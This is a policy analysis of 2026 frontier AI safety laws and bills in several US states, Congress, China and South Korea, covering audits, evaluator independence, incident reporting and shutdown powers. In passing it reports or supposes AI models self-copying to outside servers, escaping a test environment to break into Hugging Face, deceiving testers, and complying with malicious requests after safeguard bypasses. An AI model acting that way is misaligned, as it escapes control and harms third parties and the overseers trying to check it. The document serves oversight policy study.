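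Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

California makes these rights easier to enforce. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary protection during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Illinois's SB 315 has no such provisions, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

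SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who could notice a problem. For example, a software engineer outside the safety team might find that someone had altered a test result. SB 53 preserves that engineer's right under California's general labour law to report a violation, but it is less clear that the engineer could safely report a danger that involved no violation of law.

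### Registration in New York, audits in Illinois

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. It does not have to list the company's models or tests, so the state learns whom to question but gets very little help in deciding what to ask. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

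The office may matter more than the register because it charges its running costs to developers. It therefore does not have to compete for general state funds, unlike the AI Office, which relies on the EU budget. Illinois has a similar registration duty with yearly renewal, and its emergency management agency also recovers its costs from the companies.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and publication, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them at the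 developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises. In the earlier example, the auditor would check that the developer ran its hacking tests and applied the 50% limit, but would not have to judge whether 50% was safe. The auditor also cannot examine test data that the developer has deleted.

The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, but it exempts any that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some.

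### California's laws on evaluators

California, by contrast, passed two laws on outside auditors in September 2026 but did not require any developer to be audited. SB 813, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for independent verification organisations by January 2028. The agency can then designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must set out how it would suspend or remove them.

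The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A designated organisation must report to the state each year, but only on its methods, funding and governance. It does not have to report its findings on any developer.

A developer's main legal benefit from such an audit may come if someone sues it for harm. A court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, but not as conclusive. An early draft would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, along with a later plan for a state commission on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

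The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of whether a company's controls satisfy state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

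Newsom shortened the timetable within weeks. In an executive order of 18 September, he told the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to finish key work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

### Evaluators paid by the companies they assess

SB 813 allows a verification organisation to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule, and also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular result, but they do little about an evaluator's incentive to please the company in the hope of another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must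 be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then no longer lose income for writing a harsh report. A common fund alone would not stop a company from refusing to readmit a critical evaluator, since the company would still control access to the model.

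More than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed a partial solution to this problem in a letter in September. They asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let evaluators keep full editorial control. If several groups evaluated the same model, a report that held back criticism would do less damage. But companies would have to agree to this voluntarily, and some developers have sought the opposite in their contracts. If the state assigned evaluators and the law guaranteed their access, developers could not choose friendly evaluators or shut out critical ones.

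Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a separate criticism of compulsory audits, telling Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements prevent testing done just for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law demands. O'Shaughnessy's warning applies most directly to Illinois, which makes the audit compulsory but lets the developer set the standard that the auditor applies.

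### The November 2026 recommendations

In his September order, Newsom also asked state agencies and outside experts how to strengthen SB 53. One option was to place independent verifiers inside developers' offices, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its central proposal is for the state to replace the standards developers set for themselves with a baseline for all developers, and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

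Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests. They would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which Illinois's law does not guarantee. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several further proposals:

- The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to developers itself.
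- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use.

The list does not include a duty to keep logs or test records. Regular access for outside testers would make such a duty less important for evaluations, because the testers would have their own results. That access would help less after an incident inside a company, when investigators need to know what a model did while nobody was testing it.

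The most contested proposal is likely to be an emergency shutdown power, which would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills to enact them when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

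## United States federal testing: voluntary agreements and proposed laws

No federal law requires an AI developer to test a frontier model, log what the model does, or tell the government when it behaves dangerously. Companies let federal staff test their models under voluntary agreements, and no statute penalizes a company that stops. Several bills in Congress would create legal duties, some with fines of $1 million a day or more, but none has become law.

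### Duties that arise from other laws

A developer may still have to report dangerous behaviour by its AI systems under a law written for another purpose. For companies with publicly traded shares, which now include Anthropic, securities law is the most likely to apply. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require such a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rules concern the company's own systems and data, so if a developer's agent broke into another firm's servers, the victim might have to report the incident even though the developer did not. The developer still could not mislead its own investors about it.

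Data-breach laws apply when personal information leaks. Most are state laws, but federal rules cover some sectors, such as health care and banking. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by advertising safety tests it never ran. A company that says nothing about its tests runs much less risk of such action.

A developer would normally not have to report to the federal government that a model under test had tried to copy itself to an outside server, if an engineer stopped it and no investor lost money, no personal data leaked and no customer heard a false claim.

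In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their measures to protect the model from theft, and their safety test results. The order did not let officials block a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing a survey under the Act was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

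### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works under agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024 with the centre's predecessor, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. A presidential order in June and a White House framework in August kept the arrangements voluntary.

The White House Accord of 29 September added commitments on safety, including assessments by internal and external auditors. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). AP does not list Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, among the signatories. It reports that the Accord left open the possibility of future regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the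 industry.

The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In early December the Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Developers therefore had less than four weeks to find an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract. A company in a hurry will probably hire an evaluator it already knows, which does little to make the audit independent.

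Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company would not be fined for missing the December deadline, but it might face public criticism, and it would give Congress a reason to legislate. If it had advertised its commitment and then ignored it, the Federal Trade Commission might also be able to treat the advertisement as deceptive.

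Lying to a federal tester is riskier than refusing to take part. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A company that declined to give CAISI a model would probably break no law, but if it supplied a weaker model than the one it planned to release and told CAISI they were the same, its staff could face prosecution. The voluntary system therefore gives a company with something to hide a good reason not to take part.

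### Whether companies already need approval in practice

Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This seems to conflict with the Accord being voluntary, but some evidence supports it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do with drugs.

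Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to temporarily block the public release of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, because of their hacking abilities, according to the Hungarian news report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (Mandiner, 2026). He called this an awkward use of the law. Export rules restrict what foreigners may receive, but they can also delay a launch at home because a publicly released model is available to customers in many countries.

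If the Department relied on the main export-control statute, defying the Department could have had worse consequences for Anthropic than ignoring the Accord would. Wilful violations of that statute carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million each. A developer that knows this may wait for informal approval even when nobody has ordered it to.

Still, being able to delay a release occasionally gives the government much less control than requiring developers to obtain approval. A licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, what developers must submit and what standard applies. Under the export route, developers know none of this in advance. The route is also poorly suited to models deployed internally, which may never leave the company. The claim is therefore wrong if it means that every frontier model needs permission, although the government can sometimes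 hold one back.

### What the bills would change

Five federal proposals differ most in who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Price of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Nobody, on the basis of results; release is illegal if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million a day |
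| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the developer | Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, and a crime if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | None; the bill concerns shutdown | Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying an emergency order |
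| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | No approval, so no lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties |

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would be standardised and classified, and testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers are expected to.

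Under the bill, the developer would have to give the Department whatever it needed for this, including the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about how the developer built it. This is far more than any state law requires. With the weights, officials could run the model on their own computers, without having to trust the developer to supply the right version. But the government would then hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files, which thieves could try to steal from it as well as from the developer.

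Developers would have to take part in the programme and supply the materials before releasing a system. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after a report that it had tried to deceive the testers in every trial. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, and it requires the Department to propose a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The options the Department must develop include nationalisation if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

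The fine is unusual because the bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day and no maximum. A company that refused for a year would owe at least $365 million, or about 0.9% of annual revenue for a $40 billion-a-year company. The bill has no exemption for small developers, so the fine could bankrupt a small laboratory with one very large model.

The bill's terms are also very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, so a chatbot that answered in English when asked for French would technically qualify. This breadth does limited harm in the bill because the definition only guides what the Department tests for. The definition would be a poor basis for a duty to report incidents, but the bill contains no such duty.

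### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains its provisions on emergencies and state law.

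The bill places developers in three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year.
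- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

The tiers are based on spending as well as revenue, so they cover companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million a year would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but fall below California's revenue threshold for most duties.

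The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about a model that speeds up drug research but carries a small chance of helping someone make a pathogen. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have to approve each verifier's methods before granting a licence.

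Verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report. Verifiers would also have to disclose any material limits on their access, which would make it much harder for a company to present a restricted assessment as a full one.

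The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had pointed out the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

The FRONTIER Act would require more incident reports than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both count as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. As in Illinois, companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies and officials would probably argue about whether it covers escapes that staff quickly contained.

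Officials would also receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions. The bill is inconsistent on audit reports, because another clause gives officials only a redacted version on request. Like the state laws, the bill's reporting section does not require developers to keep logs or raw test results. The Energy Department bill does not require this either, although officials could ask for any logs or results that still existed.

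Most violations would cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, a point the state laws leave unclear. A large developer that failed to publish its framework for a year could owe up to $365 million, where California's law might allow a single penalty of $1 million. Operating without registering would cost a further $10,000 a day.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

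Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over a full 90-day order if each day counted as one violation. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which could matter more than the money to the executives who decide whether to obey. Outside an emergency, no official could stop a release under the bill, and no developer would need approval.

The bill might reduce the government's power in one respect, because it would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could then no longer use export law for that reason, though it might still use it on other national security grounds. This would give developers clearer rules but take away a tool that officials have apparently already used.

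On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three latest proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

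Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced a bill on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill's fines are twice the FRONTIER Act's.

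The bill covers few systems. The computing used to train a system must have cost more than $100 million, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model would therefore often fall outside the bill during its first months, when people know least about what it can do.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but as written it would probably not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion is sensible for tests that provoke bad behaviour safely inside a closed environment, but makes much less sense once the model has escaped that environment.

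### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. Under this approach, a developer that delays loses money because it cannot sell the model until it has supplied what the regulator needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government has to act first, so a developer that responds slowly can keep selling.

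The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The evaluators would test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

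The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources used to build them, and require meaningful human oversight of that work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in the table goes this far. A "rate of growth in capabilities" would be difficult to measure because the result depends heavily on which tests CAISI chose.

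Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a hospital's network without being instructed to, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. This gives developers a reason to prevent harm that tests don't cover. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

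Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, that the proposal includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the proposal in early 2027, routine testing would begin in the second half of 2028.

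### Who would do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that mandatory testing achieves little without enough testers, in a blueprint where the evaluator cannot block a model and developers can release it untested once a deadline passes. Such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and CAISI could test only two models at once, three of five models submitted in the same week could go on sale untested.

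If the deadline were removed, an understaffed agency could hold up every new model. A better rule might pause the countdown whenever the developer is late with materials and let officials extend the deadline for models with dangerous capabilities. Developers could also pay for the testing. The FRONTIER Act charges them fees, but only to cover the cost of the register.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* names CAISI and licensed private verifiers as two of the strongest ways to vet models before release. Private verifiers could grow faster than a government office, but few exist today. The FRONTIER Act gives very large developers a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity receives a licence. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days the bill allows, assessments might start about 18 months after enactment. If nobody qualified for a licence, they would not start. The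 Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent. That seems right for the next few years, provided Congress funds the testing.

More staff would not solve every problem. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools support them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Energy Department bill, for example, would require developers to take the tests but not to fix any problems found.

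### Rules that large companies can live with

Some critics fear that the largest developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, and of "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford to follow. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed similar systems of outside evaluation.

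These critics could point to Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger outline at the end of November. The outline included government power to block unsafe models and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

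A developer that already pays for careful testing benefits if its rivals have to pay too, so company support for a bill does not show that the bill is weak. The FRONTIER Act protects newcomers by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. It also requires yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A future model could be as dangerous as today's largest ones but fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to cover it.

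### Competition with China

Trump opposes rules that could slow the industry, which he sees as critical to global competition and to the stock market, according to AP. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first, but he wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

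Schiff says voluntary promises fail because of competition. A company that delays a model for more testing loses customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to do less testing than it would like. A federal law would remove this disadvantage among companies selling in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's definitions would cover even a Chinese developer that sold its models there, but a fine might be hard to collect, and no American law can make a Chinese laboratory delay training its next model.

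The objection is therefore strongest against approval requirements and limits on the pace of development, which cause delays. It is much weaker against requirements to report an incident within 72 hours or let an auditor read existing records, which take some staff time without causing delays.

### Overriding state law

The sharpest dispute has been over whether a federal law should replace state ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its effect on laws already in force is unclear. The word "new" seems to spare them, but Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also reports that her office said the bill would federalise them.

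Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to the three-year ban on state rules in the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety.

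Fiefia's own experience shows how little protection may remain if the federal government blocks state action without acting itself. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required published safety plans and incident reports, neither of which federal law requires.

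In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state law made it harmful on balance. Supporters of the July bill reply that its override is narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation points out in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. But states would still lose the power to require their own audits or reports, even if the federal ones proved too weak.

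Many legislators now prefer a federal minimum that states may exceed. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft and Trahan's revised bill all take this approach. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, but the three existing state laws are so alike that the extra burden is currently modest. However, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, while also creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

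### Prospects in Congress

In one November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question was not about whether they wanted compulsory testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass one. Overriding a veto by Trump would take the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

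Some Republicans might help pass these bills. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, and Moran is a sponsor of the Kill Switch bill. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the new Congress meets in January.

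## Rules and proposals in China, South Korea and Australia

China already requires companies to get the government's consent before offering a chatbot to the public, which is a form of what the MONITOR Act would introduce in the United States. South Korea has had a safety law for very large models since January 2026, but the law does not require consent before release. Australia's government has promised a law on frontier models but had not published a bill by early December 2026.

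### China's registry and pre-release filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two filing procedures. The older, the algorithm registry, began in March 2022 under rules on recommendation algorithms. A company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launching it. The company states what type of algorithm it uses and submits its own risk assessment. The CAC publishes the company's name and a short description of the algorithm, but not the risk assessment.

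The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for generative AI with the same kind of influence. Officials apply this description to almost any chatbot open to the public. In practice, a company launches only after the CAC has accepted its filing, although Article 17 of the Measures doesn't use the word "approval". Baidu, for example, ran its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation for months and opened it to everyone at the end of August 2023, after receiving clearance. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them in that year. An app that runs on a model already on the list usually needs only a simpler local registration.

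The company sends the provincial office its assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one AI company, according to an employee, failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed after months of guessing and adjusting.

### What the Chinese tests cover

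China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country, along with terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

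| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes ordinary questions about Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones on the same subject.

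This is a more exact test for forbidden content than anything in the EU AI Act or the US state laws, none of which sets a numerical pass mark. But each company writes its own question bank and could choose easy questions. The officials' own tests are the main protection against that.

The document has much less on dangerous capabilities. It tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no sample size or pass mark for any of these. A model that could break into a bank's network would still pass the tests in the table if it answered every political question acceptably. A separate government-backed framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is voluntary. Officials may test for such capabilities privately,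 but outsiders cannot tell because the CAC does not publish its results.

Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) describes the Chinese system as deeply tied to information control, content restrictions and state supervision. It contrasts this with the US tests at CAISI, which focus on cybersecurity and national security.

CAISI's September 2025 tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide some evidence on the gap. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it ran downloaded copies of the models, without any filters DeepSeek may use in its own app. The Chinese filing covers the app, but anyone can download the same weights, and the Interim Measures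 do not clearly require a security assessment before a company publishes them.

### Chinese logs and penalties

China's Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who runs a network to log its operation and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU AI Act sets the same minimum for high-risk systems. The Chinese duty is much broader, because it covers practically every online business, but the logs are less useful for investigating a model. A network log may show that a server sent data to an outside address, but it need not include the instruction an agent received or the tools it used.

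The CAC's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and to embed hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. A provider may supply a version without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The record helps the police trace a fake video to the person who requested it.

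China's fines are usually small. A company that gets onto the algorithm registry by hiding facts or submitting false material loses its registration and, in serious cases, is fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). A company that fails to keep network logs and ignores an order to correct this can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Higher fines, up to 10 million yuan, apply only when the failure has very serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure.

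The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties, but they let officials suspend a service. For a large developer, losing access to the Chinese market would cost far more than any of these fines. In 2024, officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing website's text generator for 15 days. In the first phase of a national campaign in spring 2025, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content. The campaign's targets included face-swapping tools and services that had skipped the filing, so the figures show active enforcement, but they don't measure how often companies falsify test results or fail to keep logs.

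### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train and that meet the science ministry's criteria for technical sophistication and risk. Several US laws use the same compute threshold. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

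When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met these conditions. Article 32 therefore placed no duties on anyone at first, but developers have since trained much larger models.

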